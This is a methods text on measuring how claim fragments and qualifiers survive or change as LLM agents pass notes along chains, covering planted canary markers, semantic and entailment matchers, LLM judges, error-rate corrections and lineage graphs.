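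Some annotation schemes cannot represent an objection. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* (title shortened), a small model labels each pair of steps with a type of dependency and rates its strength from 0 to 10. The types are inference, background, observation, meta-reflection, repetition and none. F4's link to F1 would probably be labeled an observation, as would any neutral comment on the spikes. Lee and colleagues have separate links for contradiction and uncertainty, so their scheme is the better starting point for studying qualifiers.

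The graph describes the argument as written. Lee and colleagues compared its links with measurements of which steps influenced which others inside the model, and the two did not match.

### Whether two coders agree

If two people would mark different fragments in the same note, a survival rate partly reflects who did the coding. Raw agreement is a poor check because coders often agree by luck, especially about something rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

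κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder kept their own proportions but assigned labels at random. Suppose two coders look for F4 in 100 notes. Each finds it in 10, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, which is mediocre despite the 90% agreement.

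Published figures for how often annotators agree when labelling reasoning vary widely. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled traces from two versions of one model and reached κ = 0.29 for the version trained to reason at length and 0.15 for the other. A revised labelling scheme raised these to 0.48 and 0.19. In *MR-Align* (2025), two annotators gave one or two labels to each of 775 reasoning steps. Agreement was about 0.51 when the two sets of labels had to be identical and 0.83 when one set only had to contain the other.

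Lee and colleagues did much better. On 31 traces, their annotators reached 0.89 for kinds of node and 0.92 for links on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. But one author had already divided the traces, and every annotator worked from that division. The scores show that people can agree on what a given piece of reasoning does and how it connects to the rest. The study didn't test whether two people would cut a trace in the same places, and counting surviving fragments requires that agreement first.

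Models agreed with the human annotation less on links than on node labels. The best scores, from two different models, were 0.646 for links and 0.865 for node labels, where 1 means full agreement. When a thousand chains will start from the same five-line note, it makes sense for two people to draw its graph independently and resolve any disagreements before the first run.

### Where planted phrases come from

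With a list of fragments, the researcher knows what to look for, and a marker phrase makes a fragment easier to find. One of the idea's two sources is the *canary string*, named after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) inserted sentences containing random digits into a model's training text, then tested whether the trained model gave those digits a higher probability than others, which would show that it had memorised them. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, later included a long random identifier in its files. Developers can use the identifier to keep the tests out of training data, and if a model can complete it, the tests were probably in that model's training data.

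The other source is the study of online news. Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2009), in *Meme-tracking and the Dynamics of the News Cycle*, followed quoted phrases through 90 million articles and blog posts. Quotations made good tracers because writers tend to repeat them nearly word for word. The researchers linked each phrase to longer phrases that contained most of it, then removed the weakest links until every cluster led to a single longest version. They relied on distinctive wording already in the news rather than planting phrases of their own.

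In 2026 researchers began using both approaches with agents. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a program hides canary strings in configuration files, in the places where passwords would normally be. It then searches nine output channels for them and, in tasks that span several sessions, records the session in which each one first appeared. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, append a random identifier to whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, and look for it in the agent's later actions. (A statistical watermark, which slightly biases a model's choice of words, marks a whole text and can't single out one claim.)

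Security researchers mostly want to know whether any part of a document got through, so an identifier at the end of the document is enough. A code appended to the cold-store note would track the note as a whole, but tracking F3 requires a marker within F3.

### Five kinds of marker

Each line of the cold-store note could carry a different kind:

| Kind of marker | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented name | F2: "Defrosting (the Brelvane cycle) starts at 02:00." |
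| Unusual but harmless phrase | F3: "Defrosting is therefore probably the clockwork culprit." |
| Distinctive number | F5: "Move defrosting to 04:17 and compare." |
| Planted error | F1: "The cold store shows four temperature spikes", when the log shows three |
| Feature already present | F4: the hedge "may be false" |

**Invented names** show where a piece of text came from, and randomly generated ones rarely occur by chance. The configuration-file canaries end in six characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, which gives 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities. Ordinary names are more likely to match by coincidence. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, showed each visiting web scraper (a program that collects pages) a different set of names, words and numbers, then asked chatbots about the sites to see which set appeared in the answers.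 They drew each token from at least 1,000 values, put the chance of a coincidental match at about one in a thousand, and required two matches, which lowered the chance to about one in a million. This calculation assumes that a chatbot guesses every value equally often and independently. Language models produce some names more often than others, so the real risk is higher for some tokens and lower for others. Seiden and colleagues also had to discard matches where one token was part of another, as "Port" is part of "West Port".

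An invented name fails most obviously when a summariser drops it as clutter. An agent may also mistake a name such as "Brelvane" for a real kind of refrigeration unit and start reasoning about it.

**An unusual phrase** can carry part of the claim, which makes it harder to remove without rewriting the fragment. The researcher has to measure how often the phrase appears by chance, because this depends on the model's usual wording and the subject. It is also the marker most likely to be lost in ordinary rewording. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), which uses canaries to find the account behind an agent, points out that speech transcription, page summaries and context compaction can destroy an exact string even when nobody is trying to remove it.

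**Distinctive numbers** can be used to trace a quantity or a recommendation. Agents don't choose evenly among the 1,440 minutes in a day. An unmarked chain might well suggest 04:30 and almost never 04:17. But an agent may round the number and write "around 4:15" or "after four". Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots rounded the planted numbers. They also found accidental matches, such as when a chatbot gave 2024, one of the planted tokens, as the year its training data ended. They eventually discarded all numerical matches.

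With **a planted error**, the researcher knows the correct value and can tell whether an agent copied the false claim, corrected it or dropped it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had agents pass on a work brief of twelve facts. After the third hop, the chain split into two branches, which each ran for three more hops. In one branch, Zeng replaced the name of a person responsible for a task with a plausible name that appeared nowhere else in the brief. Because the branches were identical until the swap, any systematic difference between them came from it. The wrong name was still in the final text in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. The agents used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for larger ones.

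No agent could have corrected Zeng's error, because nothing else in the brief implied the right name. The choice of error therefore determines what the experiment measures. Changing "three" spikes to "four" in F1 contradicts nothing in the cold-store note, so it tests copying. Changing the defrosting time in F2 to 03:00 conflicts with spikes at 02:00, so it also tests whether agents notice the conflict. The chance rate is how often the unaltered branch produces the same mistake. Inconsistent units can also interfere with matching. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in a financial pipeline. About 3% failed to match even before any agent had passed them on, because the numbers were on different scales in the log and the text.

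Tracking **features already present** in the text has no side effects because it leaves the text unaltered. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tracked hedges, statements of who owns a piece of information, limits on who may see it, and warnings not to disclose it. A word search can't track these because a word like "may" could appear in any sentence. They had a model score each feature as preserved, paraphrased, weakened or absent, and its scores agreed with human labels (κ = 0.74). They also reviewed 40 handoffs from prompts with no cue about privacy to estimate how often agents add such wording unprompted. Three of the 40 (7.5%) contained a restriction that the agent had added itself.

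A combination of features can be distinctive even when each one is common. Chocron and colleagues estimated how often each candidate feature occurred in 500 unmarked items, and accepted a match only if enough of the planted features appeared together. If three features were independent and each occurred in 10% of notes, all three would appear together by chance in 0.1% of notes. Hedges often cluster, though, so it is safer to count the combination directly in unmarked notes.

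### When the marker and the claim part company

A marker can disappear while its claim survives, or remain after the claim is lost. Zeng found both cases by scoring every message on whether it contained the exact wording of each fact and on whether a strong model could answer a question about the fact from the message alone. With capable agents, the search for exact wording missed facts that a reader could still recover. When agents wrote their messages as lists of labelled values, the exact-wording score after six hops was 8.3 points lower than the question score.

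With the small model, the gap reversed in three of the five formats, where the questions scored 3 to 5 points below the search. The words were still there, but the relations between them had changed, as when a note names the right person beside the wrong task. Similarly, the planted names remained in the text in 83% to 100% of chains, but the grader gave the wrong name as its answer in only 76% to 86%.

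In the cold store example, an agent that writes "the defrost cycle is probably to blame" repeats the claim in F3 without the marker phrase "clockwork culprit". An agent can also keep the phrase but reject the claim, as in "we have ruled out the clockwork culprit, so check the door seals".

Telling agents to copy the marker would not solve this. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a method for checking whether a company has used retrieved documents to train a model, adds an instruction for the model to insert a fixed sequence into its answer whenever a document contains a trigger. In a chain, an instruction like that would test how well agents obey it, but the goal is to learn what they pass on unprompted.

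### A marker for F3

A researcher who plants "clockwork culprit" in F3 should use it in place of "cause", so that it carries part of the sentence's meaning. If it were added in brackets at the end, an agent could drop it or copy it without affecting the claim.

The researcher next measures the base rate by searching for the phrase in all 160 notes from the 40 unmarked base chains. If the phrase never appears in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Each chain counts as one trial, because an agent that happened to invent the phrase could pass it on, so the limit is 3/40, or 7.5%. Running the first hop another 1,000 times without the marker could lower the limit for that hop to 0.3%. The two words also need separate counts, because "culprit" is a common word for a suspected cause and a search that accepted it alone would mostly find the model's own uses of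 it.

An agent may treat the first or last line of a note differently, so F3's position needs to vary. The researcher can run versions with F3 first, third and last. When F3 comes first, "therefore" no longer makes sense and must be removed, so the unmarked chains need the same three versions with the same edits.

The researcher then compares marked and unmarked chains. In an invented example with 200 of each, a coder checks every final note for F3's claim. A script first replaces "clockwork culprit" with "cause" so that the coder can't tell which chains were marked. The claim survives in 150 unmarked chains (75%) and 180 marked ones (90%), a difference of 15 points with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22. The vivid phrase has made F3's claim more likely to survive. With only 40 chains of each kind, the interval would have run from −1 to 31, and the researcher could have missed the effect.

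The 200 marked chains might divide like this:

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent |
|---|---|---|
| F3's claim present | 70 | 110 |
| F3's claim absent | 5 | 15 |

The phrase survives in 75 chains, or 37.5%. A researcher who searched only for the phrase would conclude that F3 usually disappears, but F3 survives in 90% of these chains and in 75% of chains without a marker. When the phrase does survive, F3 is also present in 70 of the 75 chains, and the low base rate makes it very likely that both came from the original note. The researcher can therefore use the marked chains to study where a surviving F3 came from, and take the survival rate from the unmarked chains.

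The other fragments also need checking, because "clockwork culprit" is 12 characters longer than "cause" and could leave no room for F4 under a 150-character limit.

### Rotating the markers

If F3 always carries "clockwork culprit" and F4 always carries a dull serial number, F3's higher survival rate could be due to either the fragment or the phrase. Rotating the markers among the fragments separates these effects, but every marker must fit every fragment. Invented names work because a note can refer to the Brelvane spikes, cycle, explanation, sensor or test. Five names and five fragments give 25 pairings. Running eight chains for each pairing takes 200 chains, and each fragment appears in 40 of them.

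This design marks one fragment per chain. Marking all five at once would yield five times as many observations from the same number of calls, but agents might treat a short note with five strange names as a puzzle. They might also drop some names to make room for others. A small pilot with both designs would show whether the choice matters. If F4 survives less often than F3 whichever of the five names it carries, the researcher can attribute the difference to the fragments rather than the names.

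## Recognising a fragment after it has been reworded

When "clockwork culprit" disappeared from a note, a coder had to read the note to tell whether F3's claim was still there. Checking all 1,120 notes of the cold-store design for five fragments would take 5,600 readings, or about 16 hours at ten seconds each. Two people could manage that, but not the tens of thousands of readings that a study of many different notes would need. For studies of that size, researchers use a matcher, a program that checks whether a later text contains a fragment.

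A strict matcher misses paraphrases, while one that allows more rewording may accept sentences that make a different claim.

### Exact strings and shared word sequences

A search for "02:00" takes almost no compute but misses "2 a.m." The researcher can add a list of aliases, as Wang and colleagues did to find sensitive details in agents' outputs. They built their list by labelling 144 outputs by hand, so it was complete for those outputs but not necessarily for others. They therefore also used a language model to look for paraphrases.

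Counting shared word sequences allows for some change in wording. One version divides the number of two-word sequences that the two sentences share by the number of distinct two-word sequences across both. F3, "Defrosting is therefore probably the cause", has five two-word sequences.

| Later sentence | Shared with F3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Defrosting is therefore the cause. | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Defrosting is therefore probably not the cause. | 4 of 7 | 0.57 |
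| The defrost cycle is the likely culprit. | 0 of 11 | 0 |

The denial gets the highest score, and the only sentence that means the same as F3 gets zero. Levenshtein distance has the same weakness because it also compares wording.

### Semantic fingerprints

A *semantic fingerprint* represents a fragment's meaning as numbers. It is usually a sentence embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a trained model called an encoder computes from the sentence. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words occur, and they give similar lists to sentences that would fit similar contexts. Researchers compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

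cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the first number in u times the first in v, plus the second times the second, and so on. |u| is the length of u drawn as an arrow. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), u · v is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

A toy encoder shows the effect on F3. It gives every word its own arrow of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's arrow is the sum of its words' arrows. F3 has six different words. Deleting "probably" leaves five, and the cosine between the two versions is 5/(√6 × √5), or 0.91. Adding "not" to F3 instead gives 6/(√6 × √7), or 0.93. In a sentence of 30 different words, deleting one gives a cosine of 0.98. Real encoders, unlike this one, would place "likely culprit" close to "probably the cause".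 But their output still depends mainly on what a sentence is about, which "probably" changes very little.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares three sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a strong general-purpose encoder. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81 for similarity, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" at 0.78. A sentence saying there was not enough evidence for the claim scored 0.72. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) has a similar case with another encoder, SONAR. Two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available", scored 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

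Truong and colleagues trained a new version of MPNet on negated and hedged sentences. The new version lowered the "hoax" score to 0.39 and raised the "no doubt" score to 0.85. However, in their training data, "I will probably go to school" counted as a match for "I will go to school", since the aim was to separate both from "I will not go to school". An encoder trained this way is better at distinguishing F3 from a denial of it, but it has also been trained to ignore the loss of "probably".

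In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested two encoders on many more texts. For each of 209 short questions, a language model wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 edits that changed the meaning. A good encoder should place the edits farther from the original than the paraphrases. The stronger encoder did so for 30% of the questions and MPNet for 20%. For 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the figures were 100% and 98%. In the SONAR pair, though, the negated sentence was closer to the original than the reworded one was. This is one pair from a different encoder, but it shows that a long text doesn't guarantee the right order.

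Handoff fragments are usually closer in length to the questions. The type of edit also mattered. When the paraphrases were heavily reworded and the edits changed a single attribute, such as a date, the stronger encoder passed the test on only 45% of the questions. This suggests that it may do poorly on F2, where the time is most of the claim.

Embeddings can still narrow the search to the few sentences in a note that are closest to F3, and a stricter test can then decide whether any of them makes the same claim. A word list can check the qualifier separately. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "likely", and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely". Its matching rule ignores a listed word if "not" or another negation appears among the three words before it. The second agent's "likely cause" passes this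 check, and the third agent's "is causing" fails it. But some sentences express doubt without a listed word, such as this example quoted by Truong and colleagues: "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". A person therefore still needs to read any sentence that matches F3 but has no listed hedge.

### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference model takes two texts and gives the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The order of the texts matters, since "Three spikes occurred near 02:00" entails "Spikes occurred at night", but not the other way round.

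*Propaganda AI* (2025) gives the usual definition of equivalence, which is that each text entails the other. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) combines the scores for the two directions by taking their geometric mean. A tracer loses information by combining them. "Defrosting is the cause" entails F3 if "probably" means "at least probably", but F3 does not entail it. Dropping the qualifier therefore leaves entailment in only one direction, which neither the combined score nor cosine similarity can reveal.

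Requiring entailment in both directions can also be too strict. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin." and a full sentence saying that he wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.291. The paper attributes this to the extra detail in the long answer, which the short answer does not entail. But if only that direction had failed, the average would be near 0.5, so entailment from the long answer to the short one must often have failed too. One likely reason is that "Charles Darwin." is not a complete statement without its question.

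A sentence in a handoff can be hard to match to a reworded version when it depends on the sentence before it. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), an inference model found no entailment between "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, because "it" could have meant anything. Adding the surrounding text often exceeded the model's limit of 512 tokens. A tracer can avoid this by replacing pronouns before the comparison, so that "it is the likely cause" becomes "the defrost cycle is the likely cause".

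### Five outcomes instead of two

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, keep the two directions apart and sort each output into one of five classes. They first check whether the output contradicts the original claim, with a probability of at least 0.65. If it doesn't, they check entailment in each direction and count a probability of at least 0.30 as a yes. The table applies their rule to F3, assuming that the inference model judges each pair correctly:

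| Class | Output entails original | Original entails output | Example for F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | not checked | not checked | Defrosting is not the cause. |
| Equivalent | yes | yes | The likely culprit is the defrost cycle. |
| Expanded | yes | no | Defrosting is probably the cause, as it was last year. |
| Contracted | no | yes | Defrosting may be the cause. |
| Drifted/lost | no | no | Check the door seals. |

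"Defrosting is the cause" also belongs under "expanded", because it claims more than F3 did. An invented precedent and a lost qualifier therefore get the same label, and the researcher needs a separate qualifier check to distinguish them. The threshold is also so low that if the model gives a probability of 0.35 that F3 entails "Defrosting is the cause", the rule classes the two as equivalent.

Cao and Dou used this rule to follow claims through five agents. They took the claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and chose ones that its evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent started afresh, received the previous agent's text, and had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although it had nothing to verify the claim with. In some chains the same model filled all five positions, and the researchers ran these separately for five open-weight models with four to eight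 billion parameters. The other chains used all five models in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. The temperature was 0.7, and every claim went through each chain three times. (The percentages fit 500 claims, a number that the paper does not give.)

The researchers then repeated everything with provenance records. Each agent received a structured record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the claim's transmission history, and had to return a record in the same format.

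| Outcome | One model, stage 1 | One model, stage 5 | Five models, stage 1 | Five models, stage 5 | One model with provenance, stage 5 | Five models with provenance, stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 74.7% | 62.7% | 93.5% | 31.3% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 10.0% | 14.7% | 3.5% | 28.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.0% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 10.0% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 20.7% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
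| Drifted/lost | 2.3% | 7.4% | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Unsupported share | 0.207 | 0.311 | 0.060 | 0.590 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 1 − cosine | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.019 | 0.194 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The "one model" columns are averages over the five models. To get the unsupported share, Cao and Dou split each output at sentence boundaries, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. They then counted a piece as unsupported if neither the original claim nor the available evidence entailed it with a probability of at least 0.50.

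The cosine can stay high even when the meaning changes. In the last row, which covers the full five-model sequence, the average cosine between output and original was still 0.81, although fewer than a third of the outputs were equivalent to the original claim and a fifth contradicted it.

When every agent used the same model, most of the change happened at the first stage. About 25% of outputs were no longer equivalent after one agent, and the next four agents added only 12 percentage points. Part of the early change may come from the request for a "verified" summary, which may lead an agent to correct a claim it considers false. Cao and Dou point out that an output that contradicts an unsupported claim is not necessarily wrong.

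The five-model sequence looks much worse, but the comparison doesn't show that mixing models causes the damage, because each model always had the same position. The share of equivalent outputs was 93.5% after Qwen, 90.3% after Gemma, 79.3% after Llama, 41.6% after Mistral and 31.3% after Granite, so about 60% of the decline happened at Mistral's stage. Mistral may rewrite more than the others, or any model might have done the same with a text that three others had already processed. The models differ even when they receive the same original claim. At the first stage, Qwen kept 93.5% equivalent, while the average for all five models was 74.7%, which implies an average of about 70% for the other four. Running five sequences, with each model taking each position once, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position.

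Adding provenance made a large difference, but again more than one thing changed. The record also put the claim in its own field, which encourages an agent to copy it. In the five-model sequence with provenance, every output from the first three stages was equivalent and 1 − cosine was 0.000, so these agents probably copied the claim almost word for word. A control with the same format but no information about source or support would show how much of the benefit comes from copying. Cao and Dou also recommend testing the components separately.

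They also measured how many outputs returned all the provenance fields correctly. With one model throughout, between 84% and 94% did, depending on the stage. In the five-model sequence, the figure was almost 100% at every stage except Mistral's, where it was 64.6%. The check compares each output with the record that the agent received at that stage, so it doesn't show whether a field survived the whole chain. Granite's score of 99.9% after Mistral therefore doesn't mean that Granite restored what Mistral had lost.

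All these percentages depend on the two thresholds. To choose them, Cao and Dou had a language model label 145 outputs, and a person checked and corrected the labels. They picked the pair with the highest accuracy but do not report that accuracy. The person saw the model's labels first, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake. If the sample resembled the final outputs of the one-model chains, it had only five or six contracted claims, too few to show how well the rule recognises them. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the largest class, equivalent outputs, which may be why such a low entailment threshold came out best.

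### Merged fragments

The second agent in the cold store wrote, "Three spikes around 2 a.m. line up with the defrost cycle, which is the likely cause." This sentence combines F1, F2 and F3. A matcher that pairs each sentence with its closest fragment would match it to only one of them and count the other two as lost.

Testing each fragment separately solves half the problem. The merged sentence entails F1, F2 and F3, so all three count as present. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) uses the same direction, from summary to source, when a summary sentence contains everything in a source sentence and more. The test fails when each sentence contains something the other lacks. "One sensor is a replacement and needs recalibrating" shares its first half with F4, but neither sentence entails the other. Splitting both into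 smaller pieces would reveal the match.

The other problem is deciding whether the merged sentence adds anything. No single fragment in the original note entails it, so a one-to-one comparison would classify it as new, even though everything in it came from F1, F2 and F3.

Koomullil measured this error in a system that checks answers against source passages and blocks unsupported ones. Many of the questions needed facts from more than one passage. When the system checked each answer against all the passages joined together, it wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered answers. When it checked against each passage separately and kept the best score, it wrongly blocked 35.0%. (The paper's text puts the difference at about 2.3 times, but its own figures give more than five.) Both versions caught all 264 answers with a planted contradiction. Koomullil switched from separate to joined passages after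 seeing these errors, so the difference may be smaller on fresh data.

The checker was GPT-5, a large language model, and smaller inference models may gain less from joined text. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), models trained specifically for inference did worse than a simple similarity measure at ranking evidence spread over several sentences. The paper suggests that these models undervalue sentences that support only part of a claim.

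For the cold-store note, the matcher should first test whether all five fragments together entail the new sentence. If they do, it can repeat the test with one fragment left out each time. The entailment fails when either F1 or F2 is left out, so the sentence depends on both. This method takes six tests, while testing every possible combination would take 31. It can miss a fragment whose content also follows from the others, so a person should check close cases.

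### A language model as judge

A language model prompted as a judge can read the whole note, resolve pronouns and answer a specific question, such as "Does this note still describe defrosting as a probable cause rather than a certain one?" It can also grade how much of a fragment is left. Wang and colleagues used a four-level judge that matched human labels on 92 of 100 items.

The judge's flexibility can also produce false positives. If a note contains F1 and F2 but not F3, a capable judge may infer the diagnosis in F3 and report it as present. Asking the judge to quote the words that express the fragment helps, because an exact search can then confirm that those words are in the note.

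Technical failures can also look like lost fragments. Koomullil found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 sometimes returned an empty reply or an error when their output limit was below 2,048 tokens, because their hidden reasoning had used up the limit. A script that records an empty reply as "absent" would count such a failure as evidence that the fragment was not passed on.

The researcher should choose the prompt and any threshold using one set of human-labelled notes and test them on another. Wang and colleagues fixed the threshold of their paraphrase judge before looking at outputs from two later experiments. In one of them, the judge detected 98% of the leaks from one model and 95% from another, and more than 97% of the leaks it flagged were real.

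For this test, a tracer needs both *sensitivity*, the share of notes containing the fragment that the matcher recognises, and *specificity*, the share of notes without it that the matcher correctly rejects. Overall accuracy, like raw agreement between coders, can be high simply because a fragment is rare, since a judge that always answers "absent" will usually be right. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is very common. Three models in one of Koomullil's panels agreed unanimously on 93.6% of cases, but the lowest kappa between any two of them was −0.014.

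### Correcting the survival rate

Let θ be the true share of notes that contain a fragment. The matcher finds the fragment correctly in a share θ × sensitivity of all notes, and wrongly in a share (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The observed rate p is the sum of the two:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, collecting the terms with θ gives

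p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For a matcher with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the formula corrects an observed rate of 0.50 to 0.53 (0.45/0.85) and a rate of 0.10 to 0.06 (0.05/0.85).

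If 59 of 1,000 notes contain the rare fragment, the matcher finds it in 53 of them but also reports it in 47 notes where it is absent, so nearly half of its 100 finds are false. With these error rates, the matcher overstates survival when the true rate is below one third and understates it when the true rate is higher. Without correction, the survival rates of a common fragment and a rare one therefore look closer than they are.

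Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from notes that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and n the number of notes that the matcher scored. People labelled m₁ notes that contain the fragment and m₀ that don't. The table applies this formula to 1,000 notes and 200 labels, 100 of each kind. The last column shows the result if people label 200 randomly chosen notes without using the matcher.

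| Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% margin with matcher | 95% margin from 200 hand-labelled notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | ±0.06 | ±0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |

The matcher slightly improves the estimate for the common fragment but makes it worse for the rare one. Scoring more notes would hardly help with the rare fragment, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven judges they tested, when combined with human labels, gave a more precise estimate than the same number of labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini could do so on an easier benchmark. Researchers should therefore compare labels alone with labels plus a matcher before building a matcher for fragments that rarely survive.

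### Calibration at later hops

The correction still works if survival falls along the chain, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for notes with and without the fragment. But it requires both to stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is unlikely to hold along a transmission chain. After one hop, F3 might read "defrosting is probably to blame". After four, it might be a clause in a sentence about changing the schedule "given the likely link with the defrost timer". The second version is harder to recognise, so sensitivity falls.

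Suppose F3 is present in exactly half of the notes at both the first and the fourth hop. The matcher's specificity stays at 0.95, but its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.70. At the fourth hop, the matcher flags F3 in 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 37.5% of notes. Correcting this with the error rates from the first hop gives 38%. The researcher would report that F3's survival fell from 50% to 38%, when only the matcher's sensitivity had changed. Using the fourth-hop sensitivity instead gives 0.325/0.65, or 50%.

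Specificity can change too. Later notes may contain more sentences that are on the right subject but make a different claim, such as "the defrost cycle was checked", and a tolerant matcher may accept them as matches.

Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points lower, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33.0 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this value, so when it is small, any mismatch in the error rates changes the result much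 more.

Fiedler compared models, but the same danger applies to comparisons between hops, fragments or experimental conditions. A prompt that tells agents to keep every doubt may lead them to state F4 more plainly, which makes F4 easier to recognise as well as more likely to survive. People therefore need to label a sample from each group being compared, ideally without knowing which hop or condition a note came from. Similar error rates in the samples are a good sign, but they don't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates for the two models did not differ clearly, yet the shared correction still produced a difference of several points between models that were almost equally accurate.

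When each group has its own labels, Fiedler recommends an estimator called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = human rate + λ × (matcher's rate on all notes − matcher's rate on the labelled notes)

PPI++ chooses the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. A poor matcher gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels and avoids dividing by a tiny number. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true difference. If a matcher performs this badly at the fourth hop, people should code those notes instead.

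## Reconstructing lines of descent and rates of survival

A matcher can show that F3 is in an agent's note, but not where the agent got it. In a straight chain, the only possible source is usually the previous note. In a working system, an agent may read messages from several others, open a shared file and consult its own earlier notes. To trace F3's route, a researcher turns the matches into a *lineage graph*. Each node is one appearance of a fragment in a text, and each arrow runs from an earlier appearance to a later one that may derive from it.

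### From matches to a graph

Suppose agent A wrote the original cold-store note, and agents B and C read it. Agent D read what B and C wrote but never saw A's note.

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| B | A's note | Three spikes around 2 a.m. line up with the defrost cycle, which is the likely cause. Shift defrosting to 04:00. |
| C | A's note | Defrosting at 02:00 is probably behind the spikes, but one sensor is new and its spike may be false. |
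| D | B's and C's notes | The defrost cycle is the likely cause. One spike may be false because a sensor is new. Shift defrosting to 04:00. |

To trace F3 in D's note, the researcher first lists the earlier notes that contain it, which are A's, B's and C's. The researcher rules out A's note because D never saw it, then scores the other two by how closely their wording and claims match D's. B's note scores higher because it shares the phrases "defrost cycle" and "likely cause" with D's, whereas A's has "defrosting" and "probably the cause".

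The last step is to record where the lines of descent split and merge. F3 *splits* when B and C both take it from A. D's note is a *merger*, because F4 can only have come from C and F5 only from B. D's version of F3 may be a merger too, since D read F3 twice and may have drawn on both versions. If the scores are close, the researcher should keep both arrows and their scores.

A fragment can also *reappear*. Say agent E reads B's note, which lacks F4, and the sensor log, and then writes that one sensor is a replacement. F4 is in A's and C's notes, but E read neither, so the arrow has to start at the log. If the log doesn't mention the replacement either, the fragment gets no parent. (Even an arrow between two notes only means that inheritance was possible. Testing whether it happened takes control chains.)

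### Manuscripts and memes

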